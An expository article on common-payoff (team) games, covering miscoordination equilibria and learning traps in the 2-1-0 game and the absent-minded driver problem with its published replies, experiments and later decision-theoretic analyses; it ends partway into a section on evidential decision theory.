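# When individually rational agents with a shared goal reach the best team outcome

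## Shared payoffs, best responses and the team optimum

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. Game theorists also call these identical-interest games, and engineers and economists call them team problems. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase come close to playing one, as does a team of robots whose designers score it with a single number. In some common-payoff games, the team gets the best result open to it if each player does the best it can. In others, every player can be doing the best it can, given what the rest are doing, while the team does much worse than it could, even though the players have no conflict of interest. This can happen because each player controls only its own part of the joint plan, and when the others are following a bad plan, its best response is usually to follow it too.

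The problem has come up in the philosophy of rational choice, in team theory (the study of decisions by people who share a goal but not all their information), and in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error from rewards.

### The 2-1-0 game

Two agents each choose a or b without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are the payoff that both receive.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
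|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 1 |

A *strategy* is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, given what the agent observes. Writers on learning agents call it a *policy*. In this game the agents observe nothing before they choose, so a strategy is just a probability of playing a. A *best response* is a strategy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff given the other agents' strategies. If agent 2 plays b, agent 1 gets 0 from a and 1 from b, so its best response is b. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, each a best response to the others.

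The *team optimum* is the combination of strategies with the highest shared payoff among all those the agents' information allows. In this game it is (a, a), with a payoff of 2. The information condition makes no difference here, but it matters when agents observe different things. The team optimum is then the best they can do with what each of them knows, and a planner who saw everything might do better.

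A team optimum is always a Nash equilibrium. All agents receive the same payoff, so if one could gain by changing only its own strategy, the change would raise the shared payoff above its maximum, which is impossible.

The converse fails at (b, b). If one agent switches to a alone, the payoff drops from 1 to 0, so both agents are best-responding, even though the team gets only half of what it could. An equilibrium of a common-payoff game that has a lower payoff than the team optimum is a *miscoordination equilibrium*. Team theory usually calls a Nash equilibrium "person-by-person optimal", and Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals*, describe it as a weaker concept than the team-optimal solution for this reason. Person-by-person optimality considers changes to only one agent's strategy at a time, but moving from (b, b) to (a, a) requires both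 agents to switch at once.

Two sensible people would very likely both play a, but they would do so by picking the best joint plan and each doing their part in it, which is different reasoning from best response. An agent that only best-responds starts from a belief about what its partner will do, and if it believes its partner will play b, its best response is b. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws a related distinction between two uses of equilibrium. Game theorists use it as a consistency condition on an account of rational agents, without claiming that agents will reach it, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the outcome an algorithm should reach. The pair (b, b) meets the consistency condition but is a poor outcome.

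### The landscape, and a trap in one corner

Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 play a. They randomise independently, so they land on (a, a) with probability pq and on (b, b) with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected payoff is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The derivative of J is 3q − 1 with respect to p and 3p − 1 with respect to q. Action a is therefore better for an agent exactly when its partner plays a with probability greater than 1/3. At p = q = 1/3 both agents are indifferent, so this point is a third Nash equilibrium, where J is only 2/3.

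When the agents learn by gradient ascent, each repeatedly adjusts its own probability in the direction that raises J. If both start below 1/3, both slopes are negative, so both probabilities fall. This makes the slopes more negative, and the pair ends at (0, 0), where both always play b. From p = q = 0.3, the expected payoff rises throughout, from 0.67 to 1, so the learning curve would suggest that learning was going well. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use this game to show that cooperative learners can get stuck even when they share every reward and nothing is hidden from them.

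The corner is also a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves the payoff, even if both agents change together. If both move from b to playing a with probability t, the payoff is 1 − 2t + 3t², which stays below 1 until t passes 2/3. A Nash equilibrium need not be a local optimum. At the equilibrium p = q = 1/3, for example, a small joint step towards a raises the payoff.

The two slopes add up to 3(p + q) − 2, so under small steps p + q shrinks if it starts below 2/3 and grows if it starts above. The line p + q = 2/3 therefore separates the starting points that lead to (b, b) from those that lead to (a, a). A starting point drawn uniformly at random from the square has a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, of leading to (b, b).

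The figure depends on the learning rule. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the same quantity for the replicator dynamics, in which an action gains probability in proportion to both its current probability and how far its payoff exceeds the agent's current average. They got 26% in a game equivalent to this one. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, proved that in a class of symmetric two-action games, the gradient rule reaches the better equilibrium more often than the replicator rule exactly when that equilibrium is also the less risky one, meaning that its action does best against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. Here a earns 1 against such a partner and b earns 0.5, so the gradient rule should reach the better equilibrium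 more often, and it does.

Suppose instead that a single controller chooses the joint action for both agents by assigning probabilities to the four cells of the table. Its expected payoff is 2 × P(a, a) + P(b, b), which is linear in those probabilities, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. Starting from certain (b, b), the controller can move 1% of the probability to (a, a) and raise its expected payoff from 1 to 1.01. Independent agents cannot move probability directly from (b, b) to (a, a). If each plays a 10% of the time, they reach (a, a) 1% of the time but mismatch 18% of the time, and their expected payoff falls to 0.83.

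Two agents can earn 2 without a controller if each plays action a for certain, but learning independently can leave them stuck at a worse outcome. Coordinating the agents during learning might therefore help, even if they must act separately afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a strong enough bonus for random play removes such traps, though the learners then reach the optimum of an altered objective.

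### Taking turns

Agents might do better by jumping straight to a best response than by taking small gradient steps. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) defines a procedure in which players move in a fixed order and each picks its best action given what the others are currently doing. In a general game, this procedure can cycle forever.

In a finite common-payoff game, agents who move one at a time and switch only for a strict gain must eventually stop switching. Each switch raises the shared payoff, so no joint action can recur, and there are only finitely many of them. The agents stop only at a joint action where none of them can gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Common-payoff games are *potential games*, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly the mover's gain each time an agent switches. Here the potential is the shared payoff, as Garrido-Merchán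 points out.

The argument doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the best equilibrium. If the 2-1-0 game starts with agent 1 on a and agent 2 on b, the outcome depends on who moves first. The team gets 1 if agent 1 moves first and switches to b, but 2 if agent 2 moves first and switches to a. The argument also depends on the agents moving one at a time, because if both respond at once, they alternate between (a, b) and (b, a) and earn 0 indefinitely.

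When players take turns changing their choices, the process must stop, but it can take a very long time. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs common-payoff games in which, from some starting points, the number of steps is exponential in the size of the game. In the underlying game, players sort themselves into two camps and earn more when the links between the camps are heavier. The construction then adds two players who each choose d or e. If both choose e, everyone collects a large reward; otherwise the sorting game continues as usual. At (d, d), neither player has a reason to switch to e alone because doing so changes nothing, so they can miss the large reward. If each player allows for a tiny chance that the other will choose e by mistake, e immediately becomes attractive and they no longer get stuck at (d, d).

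That remedy works because trying e doesn't lower the payoff. In the 2-1-0 game, a lone switch to a lowers the payoff by 1, and b remains the best response unless the partner mistakenly deviates from b more than a third of the time.

When agents choose from a continuum, the counting argument no longer applies, and whether best responses reach the optimum depends on the shape of the payoff. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) gives a potential game in which the best point is (0, 0), yet if agent 1 starts at 4, the best responses end at (4, −4). The same can happen with the shared payoff 5 − |x + y| − (x² + y²)/10, where the agents choose x and y and the only peak is at (0, 0). At (4, −4), an agent that moves alone towards zero loses more from the middle term than it gains from the last, though both would gain by moving together. The agents get stuck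 because the payoff has a sharp ridge along x + y = 0. The paper proves that in its setting, best responses do reach the optimum if the collective part of the payoff is differentiable. Smoothness alone is not enough, however. J(p, q) is smooth but still has a trap because it has more than one peak.

### How much a team can lose

The shortfall is 1 in the 2-1-0 game, but it can be arbitrarily large in others. If (a, a) still yields 2, but a mismatch yields −k and (b, b) yields 1 − k, an agent that switches from b on its own still loses 1. So (b, b) is an equilibrium whatever k is, and the shortfall is 1 + k. With k = 100, every agent can be best-responding at −99 even though 2 is available, because switching alone would lower the payoff to −100. Sakos and colleagues make the same point without penalties by fixing the payoff of one equilibrium at 1 and letting the other yield w. The ratio of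 the best outcome to the worst equilibrium, called the *price of anarchy*, then grows without bound as w increases.

A worst case of this kind need not be likely. In the game with penalty k, an agent prefers a when its partner plays a with probability above 1/(3 + k), so as k grows and the bad equilibrium gets worse, fewer starting points lead to it. Under gradient ascent, those starting points cover 2/(3 + k)² of the square. Multiplying this fraction by the shortfall gives the average loss, which peaks at 0.25 when k = 1 and falls as k grows further. Panageas and Piliouras similarly found that for replicator learners in the game with payoffs 1 and w, the optimum is at most about 1.21 times what the learners get on average over starting points.

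This is reassuring only for even starting points and this payoff pattern. Sakos and colleagues also saw ratios of around 1.2 in experiments with larger games, but the payoff for a mismatch was again never below zero. Games with penalties around the best outcome, such as the three-action climbing game, are a harder test.

### Stability, optimality and arrival

We can ask separately whether the team optimum is stable, whether every stable point is optimal, and whether a given way of reasoning or learning reaches the optimum.

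The two-line proof that the optimum is stable compares it with the outcome when one agent changes its strategy. The proof therefore works only if the maximum was taken over a set that includes the changed combination of strategies. If a restriction excludes that combination, for instance by requiring all agents to follow the same rule, stability needs a separate argument.

Whether every stable point is optimal depends on the game and on what "stable" means. Learning can stop at a point that is not even an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that moves a hidden state between L, M and R by choosing "left" or "right", and earns 1 whenever the state is L or R. If it chooses each with equal probability, the gradient of its payoff is zero and it earns 2/3 on average, which is the worst result of any mixture. Choosing "left" a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. Any small change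 to the even mixture would start the agent learning again, so the example mainly shows that a zero gradient does not guarantee an equilibrium.

Whether a team reaches its best outcome depends on how the agents adjust their actions as well as on the game. A game can have a bad equilibrium that the team never approaches, as when gradient learners start the 2-1-0 game at p = q = 1/2. Some rules favour the optimum wherever the agents start. In *log-linear learning*, agents revise their actions one at a time. They usually pick the better action, and they make an error less often the more payoff it would lose. Garrido-Merchán shows that in a stag hunt, where the players' payoffs differ when they mismatch, this rule leads almost entirely to the safe equilibrium worth 3 instead of the one worth 4, because the safe one has the higher potential. When agents share a common payoff, that payoff is the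 potential, so the same rule favours the best outcome. In the 2-1-0 game, with each action's probability proportional to exp(10 × payoff), the agents are at (a, a) 99.995% of the time in the long run. If they start at (b, b) and chance decides who revises next, they take about 44,000 revisions on average to reach (a, a).

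## The absent-minded driver: one person as a team of identical selves

Someone who forgets their earlier decisions must make later ones without knowing what they did before, much as a team member decides without knowing what a colleague did. The earlier and later selves want the same outcome but cannot confer. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) gave the best-known example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

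A decision maker has *imperfect recall* if they no longer have information they had earlier. The example involves a special case that Piccione and Rubinstein named *absent-mindedness*, in which the decision maker cannot tell whether they have already faced the same decision. A driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look alike, and on reaching one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. The driver knows all this at the bar but cannot leave a reminder for later.

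### The plan made at the bar

The driver would like to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, but can't carry out that plan without knowing which is which. A driver who doesn't randomise can either always exit, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1. Tossing a fair coin at the bar to choose between these plans gives an average payoff of 0.5, which is worse than always continuing. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection raises the average to 1.25, because the two tosses can come out differently and the driver sometimes gets home.

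Let p be the probability of continuing at each intersection. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3. Under this plan the driver ends up in the disastrous area on a third of trips, at home on two ninths and at the motel on four ninths. (Piccione and Rubinstein's paper once gives the best probability of exiting as 2/3, a misprint for 1/3.)

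Randomising helps only because the driver is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the mathematician John Isbell with proving in 1957 that a decision maker who never faces the same decision twice can always do at least as well without randomising. For them, the expected payoff is linear in each probability, so either 0 or 1 does at least as well as any value in between. The driver may use p twice on one trip, which produces the squared term in the expected payoff and puts the best p between 0 and 1.

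### Second thoughts at the intersection

A driver who has no coin and plans to continue passes both intersections on every trip, so on reaching one, the driver assigns each a probability of 1/2. Exiting would yield 0 or 4, an average of 2, while continuing yields 1, so the driver wants to exit. But a driver who reasons this way would have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first, where the right choice is to continue. Schwarz (2008), in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, describes the decision as unstable because deciding on either action makes the other look better.

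The driver has neither of two common reasons for abandoning a plan, a change in tastes or new information. They still want the same things, and they knew at the bar that they would certainly reach an intersection.

A coin doesn't remove the difficulty. Under the plan p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Three visits in five are therefore to the first intersection, and it seems natural for the driver to believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first. Suppose the driver now reconsiders the whole plan, choosing a new probability r of continuing both here and at any later intersection. From the first intersection this pays 4r − 3r² on average, and from the second it pays 4 − 3r, so the expected payoff is

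(3/5)(4r − 3r²) + (2/5)(4 − 3r).

Keeping r = 2/3 gives 1.6, while the best choice, r = 1/3, gives 1.8, so the driver wants to exit twice as often as planned. Yet a driver who made this revision at every intersection would average V(1/3) = 1 per trip, instead of the planned 4/3.

The driver might look for a plan that they would not want to revise. If the plan is to continue with probability p, the driver believes with probability 1/(1 + p) that this is the first intersection, and the best revision is to continue with probability r = 2/3 − p/2. Starting from 2/3, repeated revisions give 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and converge to 4/9, the only probability that the driver would not revise. Under this plan, the driver exits with probability 5/9 and has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is a ninth less than the best achievable payoff.

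### An organization with one interest

A decision maker can have imperfect recall even if no person forgets anything. In the reading that Piccione and Rubinstein take from Isbell's 1957 paper, the decision maker is an organization of many agents who have the same interests and act on different occasions. The agents may all have to follow one simple set of instructions, or they may be unable to tell each other what they have done. The organization's strategy is the set of instructions its agents follow. *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) traces a similar idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding book on game theory, which treats two bridge partners as a single forgetful player.

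In such an organization, an agent at an intersection can choose its own action but can't rewrite the instructions for everyone. Piccione and Rubinstein apply the same idea to the driver in their *modified multiself* approach. The driver's present self chooses the present action and assumes that the other self will follow the plan, whatever the present self does.

Under the optimal plan, the present self believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first intersection. Exiting pays 0 there and 4 at the second:

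exit: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5.

Continuing from the first intersection hands the decision to the other self, who exits for 4 with probability 1/3 and continues for 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. Continuing from the second pays 1:

continue: (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5.

The two actions are equally good, so the present self has no reason to depart from the plan.

This is no coincidence. If the other self continues with probability q, continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The numerator is the slope of V at q, so the present self is indifferent exactly where the payoff planned at the bar is at its peak. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes this test. (Whether every plan that passes it is optimal is a separate matter, which depends on the problem.)

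However, indifference makes the plan only weakly stable. The present self also gets 8/5 by exiting for certain, but a driver who did that at every intersection would earn 0. At the intersection, the driver has no reason to break the plan, but the only reason to keep to it is having made it.

The result also requires that the driver can randomise, for example by tossing a coin. Without a coin, the best plan is always to continue, but a self who expects the other to continue gets 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing. The usual proof that a team optimum is stable does not apply here, because if one self deviates, the two selves follow different rules, which no plan of the driver's allows. With a coin, stability follows instead from the link between the slope of V and the present self's choice.

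The result also depends on how the driver forms beliefs. The figure of 3/5 comes from counting visits to intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider counting trips, and splitting each trip's probability evenly among the intersections it reaches. Under the optimal plan, that rule gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 4/3 and continuing has one of 5/3, so the optimal plan fails the test. They find this rule reasonable too, but show that following it can lose money. In a related example, a person is equally likely to face a decision once or twice on a trip. Someone who counts trips will accept, each time they decide, a bet that wins $1.10 if the decision comes up once and loses $1 if it comes up twice. They lose $2 on a trip with two decisions, so on average they lose 45 cents a trip.

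### The replies of 1997

The journal that published the problem printed several replies alongside it. In the sharpest, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) found the example "provocative and worth having" but denied that it contained a paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection can determine the action only there. The driver knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other intersection but cannot control what happens there. The driver can coordinate the two actions only at the planning stage. This view amounts to endorsing the modified multiself approach, and it makes exiting with probability 1/3 the right plan both at the bar and on the road.

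Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, removed the forgetting altogether. The driver becomes two agents with the same payoff, and chance decides with equal probability which of them meets the first intersection. The other acts at the second one if the trip gets that far. Neither knows which position it has, but neither ever acts twice. Averaging over the two orders gives an ordinary common-payoff game:

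| | Agent 2 continues | Agent 2 exits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 continues** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 exits** | 2 | 0 |

If the agents continue with probabilities x and y, the expected payoff is 2x + 2y − 3xy. When x = y = p, this equals the driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p². The only equilibrium in which both agents follow the same rule is x = y = 2/3. In two other equilibria, one agent always exits and the other always continues. The agent who exits is equally likely to come first, which earns the team 0, or second, which earns it 4, so the average payoff is 2.

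In Gilboa's game, then, the driver's optimal plan is a miscoordination equilibrium. It isn't even a local optimum, because the expected payoff rises if one agent continues slightly more often and the other less often by the same amount. The driver cannot do this because the two selves have no names that would let a plan give them different instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their answer to the replies, point out that the driver has no way to earn 2 in the original problem. A team whose members must all follow the same rule can earn at most 4/3, and some teams of separate agents face the same restriction.

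Gilboa's version also explains why the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 on reaching an intersection. With two agents, the increase is ordinary updating. An agent doesn't get to act if its partner came first and exited, which happens a sixth of the time and always pays 0. Being called on to act rules out that case, which raises the agent's expected payoff from 4/3 to 8/5. The driver learns nothing from reaching an intersection, since every trip reaches one. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern turned this into a puzzle: the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while at the bar, but would refuse the same offer on the road.

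In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) took up the oddity with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection. At the start and at each intersection, the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of that is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, the passenger puts the chance at 1/3 and expects to gain $3.33. Both judgements are sound, because a passenger who buys at intersections buys twice on every winning trip. Buying at each intersection therefore earns an average of $5 per trip. The probability at an intersection is the right one for a bet that the passenger makes at every intersection, and using it needn't conflict with the probability at the start.

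Battigalli treated the driver as a team of selves. A plan gives each self its instructions and lets it know what to expect of the others. A later self who sees nothing unusual will assume that everyone has kept to the plan, so the present self cannot quietly change what the later one will do. Battigalli therefore lets the driver revise only the present action and what to do in situations that the original plan would never have led to. In the driver's problem, this again gives the plan of exiting with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that the idea suits teams whose members communicate badly, but noted that members can sometimes send an order even when they cannot send information. An officer in the field might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to order it to open fire.

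According to Piccione and Rubinstein's survey of the replies, Halpern instead assumed that a driver who reviews the plan does so at the first intersection. The review then looks just like the original planning problem and has the same answer. Piccione and Rubinstein could not see what justifies the assumption. A driver who wants to change the plan might infer that this must be the first chance to do so. But then a driver who is content with the plan should also be able to draw inferences, and being content does not rule out being at the second intersection.

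Bart Lipman disputed that there is one correct way to model a forgetful person's outlook. He described the opposite assumption, that the driver expects any strategy chosen now to govern later intersections too. Under this assumption, the driver again exits with probability 5/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein sided with Lipman on the general point. Aumann and colleagues had called control over the other intersection a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process convinces a driver that a change of mind now is a one-off event, and tells them nothing about what they will do in identical circumstances later. They also imagined a computer program that works out the rational lottery between exiting and continuing, and then asks the driver whether to accept the result or replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability. A driver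 who accepts whenever asked, and who expects a replacement to stay in place, will sometimes want to replace the program if it recommends exiting with probability 1/3. Only the 5/9 rule is safe from such offers, though they add that it is easy to devise some other test which that rule fails. (The reply gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, which is another slip.)

Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that committing to the best plan made in advance is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". If the driver wants a good average over trips, no plan is better than exiting with probability 1/3. The remaining disagreement is over whether a driver already at an intersection can justify following that plan by the consequences of acting now, which depends on what the driver thinks they control. The answer is clear for Isbell's organization, because its agents are separate and each controls only its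 own action. A single person can be described, with some plausibility, as controlling either only the current action or the action at every intersection.

### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make people absent-minded, and tested Gilboa's two-agent version instead. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, describe Huck and Müller's design. Two participants formed a team and received identical payoffs. One decided at the first exit and the other at the second. The roles were random, and participants made their decisions without knowing which role they had or whether their partner had already acted.

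In one treatment, Huck and Müller repeatedly drew new pairs at random. Behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which everyone randomises in the same way, which in the driver's problem means exiting a third of the time, for an average payoff of 4/3. In the other, the same two people played together repeatedly, and pairs settled on one partner exiting and the other staying on the road, which gives an average of 2 with the driver's payoffs.

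The second treatment shows how a team can escape the driver's limit. Partners who meet repeatedly build a shared history, and once one of them has become the one who exits, they no longer need to follow the same rule. Strangers have no such history to tell them apart. But neither treatment tests whether a single person abandons a plan, because nobody in the experiment forgot anything and Huck and Müller didn't ask for plans in advance. Deck and Sarangi also worry that someone who exits is gambling with a partner's money and may also deprive the partner of a decision. If people dislike doing either, the experiment will understate how much they want to exit.

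Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real absent-mindedness by distracting people. They approached students in busy places such as the student union and gave them handheld devices that showed a small highway map with payoffs. The students had five seconds to choose between exiting and staying, while also matching letters for ten cents each. Each student saw 15 maps twice over 30 periods, then took a memory test. The choice a student made the first time a map appeared applied to the first exit, and the choice made the second time applied to the second exit. Deck and Sarangi concluded that the students had become absent-minded while still behaving rationally, and that a substantial number acted as the paradox predicts.

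Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, found a problem with that comparison. Deck and Sarangi let students vary their choices on the road, but required their plans to be a single choice, exit or stay, that applied at both intersections. With payoffs of 1, 5 and 2 (the driver's payoffs plus one), the best single choice is to stay, while the best plan with randomising is to stay two thirds of the time. Some students may therefore have exited on the road because they were sensibly randomising, which the planning stage did not allow.

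Levati and colleagues let people randomise both when planning and when acting. Participants filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it at each intersection, a method similar to Huck and Müller's. They first planned for 56 maps, then met each map twice among 144 decisions, with no time limit. Across four versions of the experiment and ten sets of payoffs, participants put more weight on exiting when acting than when planning. A driver who reconsiders the whole plan would depart from it in the same direction. Under the modified multiself approach, neither action is better than the other given the optimal plan, so the approach gives no reason to expect a consistent shift towards exiting.

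Levati and colleagues also give an everyday case. Two of the authors' mothers take daily blood pressure pills and often cannot remember whether they have taken that day's.

### Later challenges

Wei Dai (2009) later criticized the replies as too complicated and asked, in a blog post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, why a driver at an intersection should not simply remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. This rule does not require a probability of being at the first intersection. When the driver has no coin, the rule still gives an answer, which is to continue for a payoff of 1, while Aumann and colleagues' test has no stable answer. A commenter on the post conceded that the rule works but found it unsatisfying because it ignores what the driver believes about where they are.

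Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver learns something by reaching an intersection. They divide the trip into two time periods and combine these with the three possible destinations, which gives six possibilities. A driver who sees an exit can rule out the possibility that it is already the second period and the driver took the first exit. By their calculation, a driver who updates on this and then maximises expected payoff should continue with probability √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, rather than 2/3. They accept 2/3 as the best plan at the bar, but hold that the driver on the highway faces a different problem.

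The quantity they maximise, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), is the average payoff per intersection visited. The numerator is twice V(p), because every trip with a positive payoff reaches both intersections, and the denominator is the average number of intersections per trip. Lowering p from 2/3 to 0.53 raises this quantity from 1.60 to 1.67 but lowers the average payoff per trip from 1.33 to 1.28. A commenter on Wei Dai's post had already derived 0.53 and rejected it because a trip that reaches both intersections involves two decisions but yields only one payoff.

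Milano and Perea support their answer with an argument about bets. The driver is offered one bet at the bar and another at every exit, all on whether he will avoid the disastrous area. A trip that avoids the area passes two exits, so the second bet is offered twice. They prove that the driver is safe from a guaranteed loss on such bets only if his odds of avoiding the area double when he sees an exit. Under the plan p = 2/3, the odds must go from 2 to 1 at the bar to 4 to 1 on the road. A driver who believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection already has those odds, since (3/5)(2/3) + 2/5 = 4/5. The betting argument therefore supports counting visits over counting trips, but it does not favour 0.53 over 2/3. For a driver who is paid once per trip, the average per trip is the better guide.

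Their answer differs from the earlier 4/9 because Piccione and Rubinstein's driver holds the same belief while comparing new plans, whereas Milano and Perea's driver lets the belief change with the plan under consideration. Milano and Perea recount that Schwarz also reached 0.53, in 2015, by treating the driver's present choice as evidence about the choice at the other intersection. If the driver instead treats the other choice as settled, Schwarz's analysis gives the modified multiself answer of 2/3.

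In the original problem, the driver considers the same two locations possible at both intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein also mentioned a different kind of forgetfulness, in which the driver recognises the first intersection on reaching it but at the second cannot tell which one it is. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption that rules out such cases and constructs an example in which the best plan made in advance is no longer the best thing to do when the time comes to act.

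## Forgetful decision makers in general: stable plans and best plans

At an intersection, the driver gains nothing by departing from the best plan if the present self can change only its present action. A plan is *stable* if no self would gain by changing only its present action, when each self weights the positions it might be in by how often the plan leads to them. For forgetful decision makers in general, every optimal plan is stable. The proof also shows why a stable plan can be far from optimal.

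### Why the best plan is stable

Change the driver's payoffs, so that the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0 and passing both pays 2. If the driver continues with probability c at each intersection, the expected payoff is

V(c) = (1 − c) + 2c² = 1 − c + 2c².

Suppose the driver raises c by a tiny amount ε. The chance that this changes the driver's action at both intersections is of order ε², so for small ε only a change at one intersection or the other matters. The driver reaches the first intersection on every trip, and continuing there instead of exiting replaces a payoff of 1 with an average of 2c, a gain of 2c − 1. The driver reaches the second on a fraction c of trips, and continuing there replaces 0 with 2, which adds an average of 2c per trip. The two gains sum to 4c − 1, the slope of V.

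A self at an intersection does the same calculation when it considers changing only its present action, except that it divides by 1 + c, the average number of intersections per trip, to turn frequencies into probabilities. Dividing by a positive number does not change which action is better. So if the present self would gain by continuing, the slope is positive, and the driver could have made a better plan at the bar by choosing to continue slightly more often. The best plan cannot be improved this way, so no self has a reason to deviate from it.

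Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for any finite problem. A plan assigns probabilities to the actions in each *information set*, a group of positions that the decision maker cannot tell apart. The probability of an outcome is a product of these probabilities. If an outcome requires an action with probability p three times, its probability contains p³. The derivative of p³ is 3p², which has one p² for each of the three occasions on which one self alone could have changed the action. Summing these terms over all outcomes gives the expected payoff from taking the action once, weighted by how often the decision maker reaches each position.

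In another of their examples, whether a self would depart from the best plan depends on whether it can change later actions as well as its present one. The decision maker chooses L or R up to three times and cannot tell the first two choices apart, but recognises the third. The payoff is 1 for LLL, 3 for LRR and 0 for anything else. The best plan is to choose L every time. At one of the first two choices, a self who could rewrite the rest of the plan would switch to R throughout and expect 1.5, because it has an even chance of being at the second choice. A self who can change only its present action would get nothing from R, because the third choice would still be L.

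Jessica Taylor proved a version of the theorem in 2016 for agents that act on their current observation and remember nothing else. Taylor's version links three ideas:

- *Causal decision theory* judges an action by what it brings about, and holds fixed whatever it does not affect, including the agent's choices on other occasions.
- The *self-indication assumption*, as applied to these problems, weighs each possible position by the expected number of times the agent is in it.
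- *Updateless decision theory* tells an agent to work out the best plan from the starting point and follow it, whatever it later observes.

In these terms, an updateless agent's plan always passes the test of a causal decision theorist who makes the self-indication assumption.

This test assesses a plan, though it is easy to mistake for a rule for choosing each action. *The absent-minded variations*, a short story about a simulated person who faces versions of the driver's problem, prompted an online exchange on this point. One commenter objected that a driver who always picks the better action will never randomise. The reply was that the condition applies to whole plans, as Nash equilibrium does. With the original payoffs, exiting is better for a driver who plans to exit 10% of the time, and continuing is better for one who plans to exit 90% of the time. The two actions are equally good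 only for a driver who plans to exit one third of the time.

The same exchange also covered a rival answer of 0.53 for the probability of continuing, which comes from maximising the average payoff per intersection. Adding a dummy intersection after the first exit gives every trip two intersections. The number of intersections then no longer depends on the plan, so the answer returns to 2/3.

### Stable plans that are not the best

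In the driver problem with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, the best plan is never to exit, which yields 2. But always exiting, which yields 1, is also stable. A driver with that plan knows that this is the first intersection. If the present self continues, the other self will exit at the second intersection and get 0, so the present self does better to exit.

The slope of V at c = 0 is −1, so continuing slightly more often lowers the expected payoff. If c rises to 0.01, the driver loses 0.01 on average because the present self sometimes continues, and gains back only 0.0002 from the rare trips on which both selves continue. The expected payoff stays below 1 until c reaches 1/2. A driver who starts below c = 1/4 and adjusts the plan by gradient ascent ends up always exiting.

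The point c = 1/4 is stable because the slope there is zero and the two actions are equally good. It is also the worst plan available, with an expected payoff of 0.875, so stability guarantees very little about how good a plan is.

The problem can also arise without absent-mindedness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with payoffs: 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 for a mismatch. This is the 2-1-0 game with one person in both roles. Going left twice is stable for the same reason that (b, b) is an equilibrium in that game, and the loss again grows without limit as the payoff for going right twice rises.

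Memory would solve the problem. Someone who remembered going right the first time would go right again, and, foreseeing this, would go right to begin with. The problem arises for a forgetful person who takes the rest of the plan as given when making each choice. They could presumably avoid it by thinking through the whole plan in advance and remembering that they had done so.

### Treating one choice as every choice

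*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what one should expect after learning that one has taken it. A driver who continues at one intersection has strong evidence that they also continue at the other, which looks the same. An evidential self therefore assumes that it makes the same choice at every visit to its current information set, and takes the plan as given only in other information sets.

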